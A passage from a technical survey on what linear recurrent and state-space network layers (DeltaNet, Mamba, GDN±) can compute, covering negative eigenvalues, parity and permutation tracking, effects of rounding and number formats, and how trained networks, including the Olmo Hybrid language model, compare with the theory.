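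Complex factors need a longer repeating string. If the Wth power of an S4D factor is positive, the string can be a 1 followed by W − 1 zeros. Sarrof and colleagues had used this input to show that layers with fixed factors cannot recognise parity by themselves if every factor's angle is a rational fraction of a full turn.

Khavari and colleagues proved that no stack of S4D and Mamba layers recognises parity. A fixed negative factor only distinguishes odd steps from even ones, as a negative self-connection does in a cascade. The proof covers diagonal layers, and they left other kinds for future work.

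### How one DeltaNet update swaps two numbers

Grazzi and colleagues proposed a small change to allow negative eigenvalues. For DeltaNet, they doubled b, so that it ranges from 0 to 2 and the eigenvalue 1 − b ranges from 1 to −1. For Mamba, they replaced each factor s with 2s − 1. Neither change slows the network, and the matrices still cannot enlarge the state. The same change turns Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues, written GDN+, into GDN±, whose eigenvalues can range from −1 to 1.

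*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with the key k = (1, −1)/√2. The matrix I − b k kᵀ then has rows (1 − b/2, b/2) and (b/2, 1 − b/2). It preserves the sum of the two coordinates and multiplies their difference by 1 − b.

| b | Result for the state (1, 0) | Result for the state (0, 1) | Factor on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 |
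| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.25) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 |

At b = 1 the update averages the coordinates, so both states become (0.5, 0.5) and no later step can recover the original state. At b = 2 the update swaps the coordinates, which keeps the two states distinct.

The network can recognise parity if (1, 0) stands for *even*, (0, 1) stands for *odd*, the symbol 1 sets b = 2 and the symbol 0 sets b = 0. On the string 1101, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0) and finally (0, 1), so the network rejects the string. In practice the state starts at (0, 0), where a swap has no effect, so a start marker first has to write (1, 0). It can do this with key (1, 0), value 1 and b = 1.

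Values of b slightly below 2 do not work for strings of every length. With b = 1.9, each 1 multiplies the difference by −0.9, and after a hundred ones less than a thirty-thousandth of it remains. A sign neuron, or a tanh neuron with a strong enough self-connection, pulls its value back towards a resting value at every step. A linear update has no such correction, so it can keep a bit indefinitely only if the factor has magnitude exactly 1. A sigmoid can bring the magnitude close to 1, but it reaches 1 only through rounding.

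### Signs of entries and signs of eigenvalues

The swap matrix has no negative entries, but one of its eigenvalues is −1. It gives the connection weights between the two neurons that excite each other and count modulo two in a positive network. A network without inhibition can therefore use this matrix, but one restricted to nonnegative eigenvalues cannot.

The two restrictions coincide for diagonal matrices. In a triangular matrix, which has only zeros on one side of the diagonal, the eigenvalues are also the diagonal entries, but the remaining entries may have any sign. A cascade's weight matrix is triangular, and its diagonal entries are the neurons' self-connections. This is why restricting the signs of self-connections in a cascade has a similar effect to restricting the signs of eigenvalues in a linear network, even though only the cascade applies a non-linear function at each step.

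The design in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) shows that negative entries matter little when a matrix is not diagonal. Each of its transition matrices can have one non-zero entry per column. If these entries are all 1, the matrix for a symbol can encode the automaton's transitions on that symbol by moving the activity of each state's coordinate to the coordinate of its successor. One layer with N coordinates can then simulate any automaton with N states, much as Minsky's network did, and it needs no negative entries.

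### Counting to three takes a rotation

A negative eigenvalue gives a state that alternates between two values, which is not enough to count modulo three. Grazzi and colleagues proved that, when m is not a power of two, a one-layer network can count ones modulo m only if the matrix for the symbol 1 has a non-real eigenvalue. In a deeper network, some product of the matrices in at least one layer must have such an eigenvalue.

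Periods that are powers of two are an exception because real eigenvalues can double a period repeatedly. The first layer alternates at every step, the second uses this signal to reverse its own state at every second step, and so on. In cascades with fixed self-connections, the period can double only once.

Diagonal networks with real factors cannot count modulo three at any depth, because a product of real diagonal matrices is still real and diagonal. A single DeltaNet matrix is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues, but a product of two such matrices can be a rotation. At b = 2, the update reflects the state in a mirror perpendicular to k. Two reflections in mirrors 60 degrees apart rotate the state by 120 degrees, and three such rotations return it to its starting position.

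A network can combine two reflections by using two layers, where the first marks steps as odd or even and the second alternates between the reflections. It can also apply both reflections for a single symbol.

### Several updates for each symbol

Siems and colleagues' DeltaProduct applies several DeltaNet updates for each symbol, each with its own key, value and b. Its transition matrix is the product of the transition matrices of those updates.

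Swapping objects i and j takes one update at b = 2, with a key that has 1/√2 in position i, −1/√2 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Moving three objects round in a circle takes two swaps, for example from (x, y, z) to (y, x, z) and then to (y, z, x). Any rearrangement of n objects takes at most n − 1 swaps, so a single layer with n − 1 updates per symbol can track n objects. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of updates, but the network can skip an update by setting its b to 0.

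The keys have to differ, because two updates with the same key and coefficients b₁ and b₂ are equivalent to one update with coefficient b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂, and they cancel out when b₁ = b₂ = 2. The updates also have to be applied one after another, because subtracting all the terms b k kᵀ from the identity at once would give a matrix that could enlarge the state and, being symmetric, could not rotate it.

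Additional updates help much less without the wider range of b. Grazzi and colleagues showed that a product of any number of updates with b between 0 and 1 either is the identity or shrinks the state in some direction, so it can never be a swap or a rotation.

Extra layers can sometimes replace extra updates. Siems and colleagues proved that two layers with one update per symbol can track the symmetries of a regular polygon with any number of sides. For a triangle, these are the six arrangements of three objects. The first layer tracks whether the numbers of rotations and reflections so far are odd or even, and the second uses this to choose one reflection for each symbol.

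### Why five objects defeat diagonal networks

Diagonal matrices commute, which means that the order in which they are multiplied does not affect the result. The order of swaps can matter, because swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing it in the reverse order.

The input term weakens this argument, because the result of applying the updates h ← 2h and h ← h + 1 also depends on their order. However, Shakerinava and colleagues proved that the input term does not help diagonal networks with complex factors and finite precision on tasks in which every symbol permutes the states.

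1. A coordinate that shrinks, grows without limit or drifts steadily for some symbol is of no use for such a task, and the network can do without it.
2. Each remaining coordinate moves around a fixed centre in the complex plane.
3. If two symbols had different centres, some combination of symbols would shift the coordinate by a fixed amount, and repeating it would carry the coordinate away without limit.
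4. All symbols therefore share one centre, and rotations around the same centre commute.

One layer can therefore track permutations only if the order in which they are applied does not matter. More layers help if the task can be split into parts that each meet this condition. For three objects, one layer can record whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a second can record how far the arrangement has rotated, counting each rotation forwards or backwards depending on the first layer's output.

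Groups of permutations that break down completely in this way are called solvable. The permutations of four objects need three layers. The permutations of five objects are not solvable, because their even permutations form a simple group in which the order of composition matters.

| Task | Complex diagonal layers needed | DeltaProduct updates per symbol that suffice in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 |
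| Counting modulo three | 1 | 2 |
| Arrangements of three objects | 2 | 2 |
| Arrangements of four objects | 3 | 3 |
| Arrangements of five objects | no number is enough | 4 |

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, had already reached the same conclusion about five objects by a different argument, which lets the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the string's length. The argument compares two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. NC¹ contains those that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

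A diagonal network needs only long sums and products of ordinary numbers, which fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute, so every problem it can solve is in TC⁰. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, by a result David Barrington published in 1986. If a diagonal network could track them, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but this is a conjecture, and the 2024 result depends on it. The argument of Shakerinava and colleagues doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it applies only to finite precision.

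RWKV-7 also goes beyond diagonal matrices, by adding a term like DeltaNet's to a diagonal matrix. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) makes a similar change to Mamba-3, whose designers had tested it on parity and modular arithmetic but not on arrangements of five objects.

### What GDN± can recognise

Grazzi and colleagues showed that products of DeltaNet updates with eigenvalues from −1 to 1 are enough to recognise every regular language. Their construction gives each part of a Krohn–Rhodes cascade its own layer, so an automaton with m states might need up to 2ᵐ layers, with up to m updates per symbol.

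In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduced this to four layers with one update per symbol. Their result covers weighted automata, which assign each string a number by multiplying together one matrix for each of its symbols. An ordinary automaton is the special case in which every column of each matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

One symbol may require a matrix that a single DeltaNet update cannot produce. The network therefore processes the string in blocks of several symbols, which gives it several updates per block. The first three layers compute matrices of DeltaNet's form whose product equals the product of the matrices the block requires, and the fourth layer multiplies them together one step at a time.

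*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) concludes that GDN± networks with a fixed number of bits, and a fixed prefix before the input, can track the state of any finite automaton. A network with a fixed number of bits can recognise only regular languages, so these networks recognise exactly the regular languages.

### What a non-linear update still adds

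With a fixed number of bits, non-linear recurrent networks also recognise exactly the regular languages, so they recognise no languages that GDN± cannot. The two differ when the number of bits can grow with the length of the string.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues showed that non-linear networks with a growing number of bits can follow a path through a list of links. Each link leads from one numbered point to a later one, and every point has at most one outgoing link. The task is to decide whether the path from a given start reaches a given target. The network can store the number of the current point and compare it with each link in turn. Linear networks can solve this problem at every length only if it has much shallower circuits than anyone has found.

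The same result explains why linear networks are easier to parallelise. A circuit that imitates a transformer on n tokens needs a depth that grows with log n, which is about 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. For linear recurrent networks, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues estimate about three times that depth. For non-linear networks whose number of bits grows with log n, the best known circuits have a depth of order (log n)², which is 256 to 400 at these lengths. If the number of bits grows polynomially in n, non-linear networks can solve problems that probably have no efficient parallel solution.

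These are limits on exact computation for every possible non-linear network. Some methods do parallelise non-linear networks by guessing all the states at once and improving the guesses in repeated rounds. Mishra and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a given network will need. They propose using few non-linear layers, or even just one among many linear layers.

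According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers with standard attention and a fixed number of bits can track little more than variables that never change once set, which is less than either kind of Gated DeltaNet can track. An idealised transformer whose number of bits grows with log n falls between the two kinds. It can track every automaton whose permutations are solvable, including parity, but not permutations of five objects if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Transformers are better at recall than recurrent networks because they can look up any earlier token, whereas a recurrent network has to fit the whole text into a state of fixed size. Merrill, Li and colleagues therefore combined attention with GDN± layers in Olmo Hybrid. They proved that such a hybrid can follow a series of swaps among five pointers and then look up the bit that one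 of them points to, which neither kind of layer can do alone if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

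## How rounding and number formats change the sign results

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. The theorems about non-negative eigenvalues simplify this rounding or do not specify its details. These details matter because in some number formats a network without negative eigenvalues can count.

### Arithmetic as part of the network

Regrouping a sum does not change its result in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit floating point, which keeps only 24 significant bits. In that format 1 + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴, so (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) gives 1. Nowak and colleagues conclude that a network's formula does not by itself determine what the network computes. A full description must also specify the order of operations within each update, and each update must finish before the next begins. Compilers and processors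 often regroup operations for speed, and may do so differently from one run to the next.

Once the order is fixed, each input symbol defines a function from the finite set of stored states to itself, and a string applies its symbols' functions in turn. The functions that strings produce form the network's transition monoid, which is finite. The network can count only if one of these functions takes some states round a cycle.

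### Diagonal layers in floating point

In a diagonal layer, each coordinate z of the state changes independently. An update multiplies z by a factor a, rounds, adds a number b and rounds again. If a is not negative, all four operations preserve order, so a larger old value never leads to a smaller new one. The value of z after each repetition of a string therefore settles, as in Kremer's argument for cascades. Because the format has finitely many values, z measured at these points eventually stops changing.

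Nowak and colleagues use this to show that diagonal networks with non-negative factors, computed in floating point, recognise only star-free languages. Their proof accounts for rounding at every step and allows values to overflow to infinity. It excludes only the error value that results from operations such as 0/0.

With negative factors, each update either preserves or reverses the order of values, so a single coordinate can alternate between two values but cannot follow a longer cycle.

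### A counter that wraps around

Four-bit unsigned integers run from 0 to 15. On most hardware, a sum that goes past the maximum wraps around and continues from 0, so 15 + 8 gives 7. Nowak and colleagues use this to build a parity counter with one state, which starts at 15. At each step, the network multiplies the old state by 1, then adds 8 if the symbol is 1 and nothing if it is 0. It accepts if the final state is 15. On the string 1101, the state goes from 15 to 7, 15, 15 and 7, so the network rejects the string.

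This contradicts the theorem of Sarrof and colleagues, which they stated for finite precision in general. Nowak and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires floating-point arithmetic.

The counter needs integers that wrap around. Machine-learning software often clamps integers instead, replacing any result above the maximum with the maximum. A clamped version of this counter stops at 15 however many ones it reads. Clamping preserves order, so the argument for floating point also applies to diagonal layers with clamped integers.

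Banning negative factors also means little under wraparound. When only the remainder after division by 16 is kept, multiplying by 15 has the same effect as multiplying by −1. It turns 1 into 15, and it turns 15 back into 1, because 15 × 15 = 225 leaves a remainder of 1.

Adding 4 instead of 8 takes the state through a cycle of four values, and adding 1 takes it through a cycle of sixteen. A layer with p-bit integers can therefore count modulo any power of two up to 2ᵖ. The paper's appendix proves that these networks cannot count modulo six or any other number that is not a power of two, so the abstract's claim that they can count modulo every even number is too strong. Floating-point networks with negative factors recognise the same languages as the wraparound networks but need more layers, for example two to count modulo four.

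### When clamping makes a linear update non-linear

For layers that are not diagonal, even clamping can add computing power. Suppose the format holds the integers from −c to c. Subtracting c, clamping and then adding c back turns every negative value into 0 and leaves positive values unchanged. This is the rectifier, a standard non-linear function in neural networks. Without clamping, the subtraction and addition would cancel out. Nowak and colleagues use the rectifier to show that a recurrence that looks linear can simulate any finite automaton.

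Minsky's four-neuron network for parity can be written as a linear network with clamping. Each neuron becomes active if its input sum is 2, so it can subtract 1 from the sum and set negative results to 0. With c = 1 and a clamp after each complete sum, the update formula contains only added constants and a fixed matrix with eigenvalues 2, 0, 0 and 0. A linear network with these eigenvalues could not recognise parity in exact arithmetic, but it can with clamping.

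### How rounding lets GDN+ count to two

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that GDN+ with a fixed number of bits can recognise every star-free language and some languages that are not star-free. For the star-free languages, its layers form a cascade of flip-flops.

The language that goes beyond these is `(11)*`, which the paper writes as (aa)*. The construction uses fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a fixed unit, here 1/25. The network rounds every product to the nearest multiple. For the symbol 1, the key is k = (−3, 4)/5 and b = 1, which gives the matrix

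A = I − k kᵀ, with rows (16, 12)/25 and (12, 9)/25.

The matrix with rows (16/25, 12/25) and (12/25, 9/25) has eigenvalues 0 and 1. Suppose the state is (9, 8), in units of 1/25, and each product is rounded to the nearest unit before the products are added. For the first coordinate, 16 × 9/25 = 5.76 and 12 × 8/25 = 3.84 round to 6 and 4, which add up to 10. For the second, 12 × 9/25 = 4.32 and 9 × 8/25 = 2.88 round to 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The new state is (10, 7). In the next step, the products for the first coordinate, 6.4 and 3.36, round to 6 and 3, and those for the second, 4.8 and 2.52, round to 5 and 3, so the state returns to (9, 8).

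The state therefore alternates with each 1. The network can tell the two states apart because the coordinates differ by 1 in one state and by 3 in the other. Setting b = 0 for the symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged, so the same layer can recognise parity.

The order-preserving argument does not rule out this cycle, even though the matrix has no negative entries. When the network moves from (9, 8) to (10, 7), one coordinate rises and the other falls, so neither state is above the other. Two neurons that excite each other can alternate in activity for the same reason.

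### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

Grazzi and colleagues proved that no linear recurrent network with non-negative eigenvalues can recognise `(11)*`. Their proof assumes that the network computes the state exactly and only then rounds it to a stored value. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) explain that real implementations round within each update, which generally makes the update non-linear and can give a different result.

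In exact arithmetic, A takes the state (9, 8) to (9.6, 7.2) and then leaves it unchanged. Rounding this state at the end gives (10, 7) after any number of ones, as the theorem requires. The counter works only because the format cannot store (9.6, 7.2), so the state keeps jumping between two neighbouring values.

Other ways of rounding also stop the counter. The next table compares exact arithmetic with three ways of rounding, all starting from (9, 8) in units of 1/25.

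| Ones read | Exact arithmetic | Round every product | Round each coordinate once, after adding | Compute h − k(kᵀh), rounding every product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9.6, 7.2) | (10, 7) | (10, 7) | (10, 7) |
| 2 | (9.6, 7.2) | (9, 8) | (10, 7) | (10, 7) |
| 3 | (9.6, 7.2) | (10, 7) | (10, 7) | (10, 7) |
| 4 | (9.6, 7.2) | (9, 8) | (10, 7) | (10, 7) |

Only the third column counts. The fourth is closer to common practice because, as Nowak and colleagues note, fixed-point hardware typically adds up a matrix product in a wider register before rounding. The last column uses DeltaNet's own form of the update, which in exact arithmetic is equivalent to multiplying by A.

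*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also contradicts itself on this point. Its summary of the theory describes GDN+ as "limited to aperiodic problems", meaning star-free ones, but its Theorem 1 proves that GDN+ is not limited to them in the paper's own number format. The theorem is the more reliable of the two, because the calculation behind it is correct. It gives only a lower bound, and the paper leaves open exactly which languages GDN+ can recognise.

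### Counting by rotation in exact arithmetic

Rounding is not needed if the transition matrices can be more general than those of GDN+. The paper's second construction counts copies of 01 modulo two, using these matrices for the two symbols:

A₀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and A₁ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

A₀ and A₁ are both triangular with ones on the diagonal, so the only eigenvalue of each is 1. Reading 0 and then 1 multiplies the state by A₁A₀, which has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). This product has non-real eigenvalues and is, in suitable coordinates, a rotation by 60 degrees, so reading 01 six times returns the state to its starting value.

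| Copies of 01 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The network accepts in the states that represent an even number of copies of 01. All the numbers are small integers, so none are rounded. The proof covers only strings made of copies of 01, but a complete recogniser for `(0101)*`, or (abab)* in the paper's notation, needs only two more flip-flops to reject strings that do not alternate.

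This does not contradict the impossibility theorem either. As Khavari and colleagues point out, the theorem's proof considers a single repeated symbol, which multiplies the state by powers of one matrix. Powers of A₀ or of A₁ alone never cycle. Products of different matrices can cycle even when each matrix has only non-negative eigenvalues, except in diagonal layers.

According to the paper, a network could also use the product A₁A₀ as its matrix for a single symbol and so recognise `(11)*`. The two factors have only non-negative eigenvalues, but their product does not, so the theorem does not apply to this network.

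GDN+ cannot use this method, because no product of its matrices can act as a rotation. It also cannot represent A₀, which takes (0, 1) to the longer vector (1, 1). A design that allows matrices like A₀ cannot guarantee that the state stays bounded. For example, a run of n zeros takes (0, 1) to (n, 1).

### Would these counters survive in practice?

The rounding counter works with any unit that can represent the matrix accurately enough. With three decimal places, for example, the state alternates between (0.009, 0.008) and (0.010, 0.007), and any value of b from 0.98 to 1 gives the same cycle. The paper gives another example with two decimal places, which also works, although both of its printed calculations have 0.48 in one place where they should have 0.64.

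It does not tolerate errors in the state. If one coordinate is off by one unit, the state can be (10, 8) or (9, 7), and A leaves both unchanged, so the counting stops permanently. By contrast, the smooth parity network with H = 6 recovers from noise of up to 0.069 on every neuron at every step.

The calculation above does not apply to floating point, which stores small numbers in finer steps than large ones and so would round the products more finely than their sum. The paper gives no floating-point version, but one may exist, since the order-preserving argument covers only diagonal layers.

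Training in parallel also stops this counter from working, because it merges several updates into one. Siems and colleagues note that DeltaNet-type layers process text in chunks this way. Merging two of the counter's updates multiplies A by itself, and the result is A again, even with every product rounded to a multiple of 1/25. A merged block of any number of ones therefore takes (9, 8) to (10, 7), whether that number is odd or even. The wraparound counter avoids this problem because wraparound addition and multiplication give the same result in any grouping.

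Gradient descent is also unlikely to find the rounding counter because training software normally computes gradients as if there were no rounding, and without rounding the state does not alternate. Nowak and colleagues prove that their networks exist but make no claim about whether training can find them. The GDN+ researchers worked out the numbers for their constructions interactively with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They found that trained GDN+ networks could handle some tasks that involve modular addition, but their theorem does not show that those networks relied on rounding.

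Rounding also affects networks that have negative eigenvalues. Swapping two coordinates with a DeltaNet update requires a key with entries of ±1/√2, which no fixed-width format can store exactly. Suppose the network stores 0.7071 and computes everything else exactly. Each swap then multiplies the difference between the coordinates by about −0.99996, so after about 18,000 swaps the difference is half its original size. If the network also rounds the state to four decimal places after every update, a swap turns (1, 0) into exactly (0, 1), and the error does not accumulate.

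Rounding does not always help in this way. A rotation by 120 degrees, which counts modulo three, requires the number √3/2. Siems and colleagues warn that small errors in a rotation's angle can accumulate over many updates, and that their exact constructions do not guarantee correct results at every length.

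## What trained networks do with this capacity

The constructions described so far derive the weights from an automaton, whereas training starts from random weights and example strings. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers look for an automaton inside it or test it on strings much longer than the training examples.

### Automata inside trained networks

Much of this work uses seven simple languages of bit strings that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The first contains the strings with only ones, the fourth the strings without three zeros in a row, and the sixth the strings in which the numbers of zeros and ones differ by a multiple of three. In the early 1990s Lee Giles and colleagues trained second-order networks on such languages and extracted automata from them. They divided each neuron's range into a few intervals, which cut the network's state space into boxes.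 Each box the network visited became a state of the automaton, and moves between boxes became its transitions.

In 2017 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav replaced the fixed boxes with a learning algorithm that queries the network. The algorithm proposes an automaton, searches for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and revises the automaton whenever it finds one.

An extracted automaton describes the network on the strings tried. If the network's states gradually become less distinct, the two may agree for a hundred symbols and then disagree, and the automaton may be right where the network is wrong. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, mention another common criticism, that dividing a continuous space creates artificial discrete states.

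A proof that a network matches an automaton on strings of every length requires a region of state space for each state of the automaton. The network must start in the correct region. From every point in a region, not just the sampled ones, each symbol must move the network to the correct next region, and the output must be correct throughout the region. The encodings of Carrasco and colleagues come with such regions, defined by their limits on high and low values, but extracting an automaton from samples does not provide them.

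Some languages are harder to learn than others of similar size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata*, relate this to the balance between accepted and rejected strings. Tomita's first language contains one string of each length, while the sixth contains about a third of all strings at every length and is much harder for networks to learn. Changing any single symbol of a string in the sixth language takes it out of the language, so the network must take every symbol into account. But "ends with 0" gets the same top score on the proposed measure, even though membership depends only on the last symbol. The number of symbols that affect membership seems a better guide to difficulty than the balance.

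### Noise during training

Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks of 20 tanh neurons on the seven Tomita languages, parity, and the strings that begin with *b* and end with *a*. During training they added noise to each neuron's input sum, equal to the neuron's previous activity times a random number with standard deviation 1. This noise changes the output a lot on the steep part of the tanh curve but hardly at all on the flat parts near −1 and 1, so training pushed the outputs of the active neurons to those two extremes. A penalty on large weights made unnecessary neurons inactive.

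Tomita's third language excludes strings in which an odd-length run of one symbol is followed by an odd-length run of the other. In a network trained on it, only four of the 20 neurons stayed active, and the network's states formed eight tight clusters. For each symbol, all the sampled points in a cluster moved to the same next cluster. Merging equivalent clusters left the five states of the minimal automaton. The method worked for all nine languages. In a network trained to add numbers in base 4, only one neuron sent signals back into the recurrent layer, presumably to hold the carry.

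Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained their networks on strings of at most 100 symbols, then ran 20 networks per language on strings of a million symbols. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the two languages for which they plot the results. An LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita's third language, and much earlier on the language of strings that begin with *b* and end with *a*. The second language requires only memory of the first symbol, so failures on long strings can occur even when no counting is needed.

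When the researchers pushed a state out of its cluster, the network brought it back within a few steps. This fits Casey's theorem that a network robust to bounded noise has a separate region for each state of the automaton. A test on a million symbols does not cover every length, but the return to the clusters is a reason to expect the same behaviour on longer strings.

Training can also merge states without added noise. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) reports automata extracted from a network after every pass through the training data, as the network learned to output the parity of a string after each bit. The automaton began with few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training string, which amounts to memorising them. As the training error reached zero, the states merged until only finitely many remained, and the network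 became correct on all the test data. The proposed cause is continuity. If two nearby states should produce the same output, moving one towards the other often reduces the error faster than correcting each separately.

### Training with and without negative eigenvalues

Grazzi and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks with each eigenvalue range on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

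| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic, no brackets | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| sLSTM (non-linear recurrent) | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues in [0,1] | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues in [−1,1] | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues in [0,1] | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues in [−1,1] | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

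With the wider range, the networks went from failing parity completely to solving it perfectly. On arithmetic without brackets, the wider range helped DeltaNet much more than Mamba, whose diagonal matrices allow it to count only modulo powers of two. No network did well on arithmetic with brackets, which the theorems do not cover because it is not a regular language.

A best-of-three score shows that training can find a solution, but not whether it usually does. Results also vary between laboratories. The sLSTM's designers reported a perfect score on arithmetic without brackets, but Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce it.

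Tracking five objects shows more clearly how far training can fall short of capacity. When each input either swapped two objects or changed nothing, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, whereas a five-layer one with the narrow range generalised only slightly beyond the training length of 32. When the inputs could be any of the 120 rearrangements, no network got a whole sequence right even at length 30, within the training range. Yet later theory shows that four layers of this type can recognise any regular language, given suitable weights and enough width. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens helped, because the network could then apply four updates to it. Trained this way, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

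Other studies compare wider sets of architectures, often training on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing on up to 500. In *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024), no standard architecture, not even a simple non-linear recurrent network, generalised perfectly on every task. The best of 96 Mamba runs on an arithmetic task averaged 91.6% accuracy within the training lengths and first fell below 99% at length 22. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), an LSTM was perfect on all the tasks. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but together they show that non-linearity alone does not guarantee perfect generalisation. A large number of states need not prevent generalisation. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) reports recurrent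 networks that generalised on automata with more than 100 states, in a variant of the problem with infinite strings.

For transformers, the evidence on whether theory predicts training is mixed.

- The 2025 study of fixed-precision transformers tried five random starts and three learning rates per language. The transformers succeeded on every language that its theory allows and failed on all the others, including some that more generous theories permit.
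- *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) found a similar match for the even rearrangements of five objects. The depth that trained transformers needed grew only with the logarithm of the string's length, while at fixed depth the width had to grow exponentially.
- *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found exceptions. Transformers learned some languages inside and some outside each class that earlier theories had proposed. They also generalised differently on `(ab+bbaa)*` and `(ab+aabb)*`, where + means "or", although the two languages have nearly the same structure.

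The transformers trained in the fixed-precision study were exactly the kind its theorem describes, which may explain why the training results matched the theory so well. The result does not necessarily apply to every transformer design.

### Tracking variables in code

In most of these experiments, the network receives the correct state after every symbol during training. A language model, however, learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text, which rarely states the full state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns the rearrangement task into records of Python sessions. The commands rearrange five variables, and an occasional print statement reveals part of the current state. The print statements don't reveal the whole state because the network could then ignore all the earlier commands.

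They trained three networks of 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 such records, each with 8 to 64 commands and a reveal after every one to eight. A DeltaNet with eigenvalues in [−1,1] learned to track the variables in all five runs and still tracked them on records with 128 commands and a reveal only every 16. A DeltaNet with eigenvalues in [0,1] and a transformer did not learn the task reliably. In a separate test, a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, lost accuracy as the reveals became rarer and never learned to follow full rearrangements.

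The researchers also checked how the successful network worked. Each DeltaNet layer contains several units called heads, each with its own state and coefficient b. When b equals 2, it produces an eigenvalue of −1. One head in layer 12 kept b close to 2 on most commands, and its keys varied in far fewer directions than those of other heads. When the researchers gradually reduced the range of b to [0,1] in one head of that layer at a time, the network's accuracy fell only when they restricted this head. This shows that the network's answers depend on the negative eigenvalue, which makes it stronger evidence than clusters.

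### When the network cannot see what happened

Every command in these records shows exactly which variables move. Real programs contain random choices, hidden data and calls to other systems, so a reader may have to track a probability for each possible state. Siems and colleagues argue that linear networks are poorly suited to this, even with negative eigenvalues.

Their example has three states, with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2. In one step, states 2 and 3 each pass half of their probability to state 1, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A print statement then shows that the system is not in state 1. The remaining values are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, and dividing them by their sum restores 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

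A linear network can remove the excluded state, but unlike a non-linear network, it cannot divide within its update, because the divisor depends on the old state. The output layer has to do the division instead, so the stored values halve in every round. In 16-bit half precision they reach zero after 24 rounds, and no later division can recover them.

A more compact method stores the probability that each position contains each object. For five objects this takes 25 numbers instead of 120. When a print statement reveals an object's position, the input term can write a 1 into the corresponding entry, restoring that entry to full size. This works if the print statements regularly reveal every object. If the program keeps making an uncertain swap of objects 2 and 3 and then reveals only object 2, the entry for object 3 halves each time.

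These examples rule out two natural methods, but not every linear network. Finite precision allows only finitely many lists of probabilities, so an automaton could in principle track them, and a linear network could simulate that automaton. For ten objects, with ten levels for each independent probability, the automaton would need about 10⁸¹ states.

### How much Olmo Hybrid owes to negative eigenvalues

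Merrill and colleagues tested these layers at a much larger scale in Olmo Hybrid, a language model with seven billion parameters trained on about six trillion tokens. They built it to be comparable with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size, but replaced three quarters of the attention layers with GDN± layers. The hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 35% fewer to reach the same prediction error on web text.

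On RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of this gap comes from a difference in how the two models were adapted to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9.

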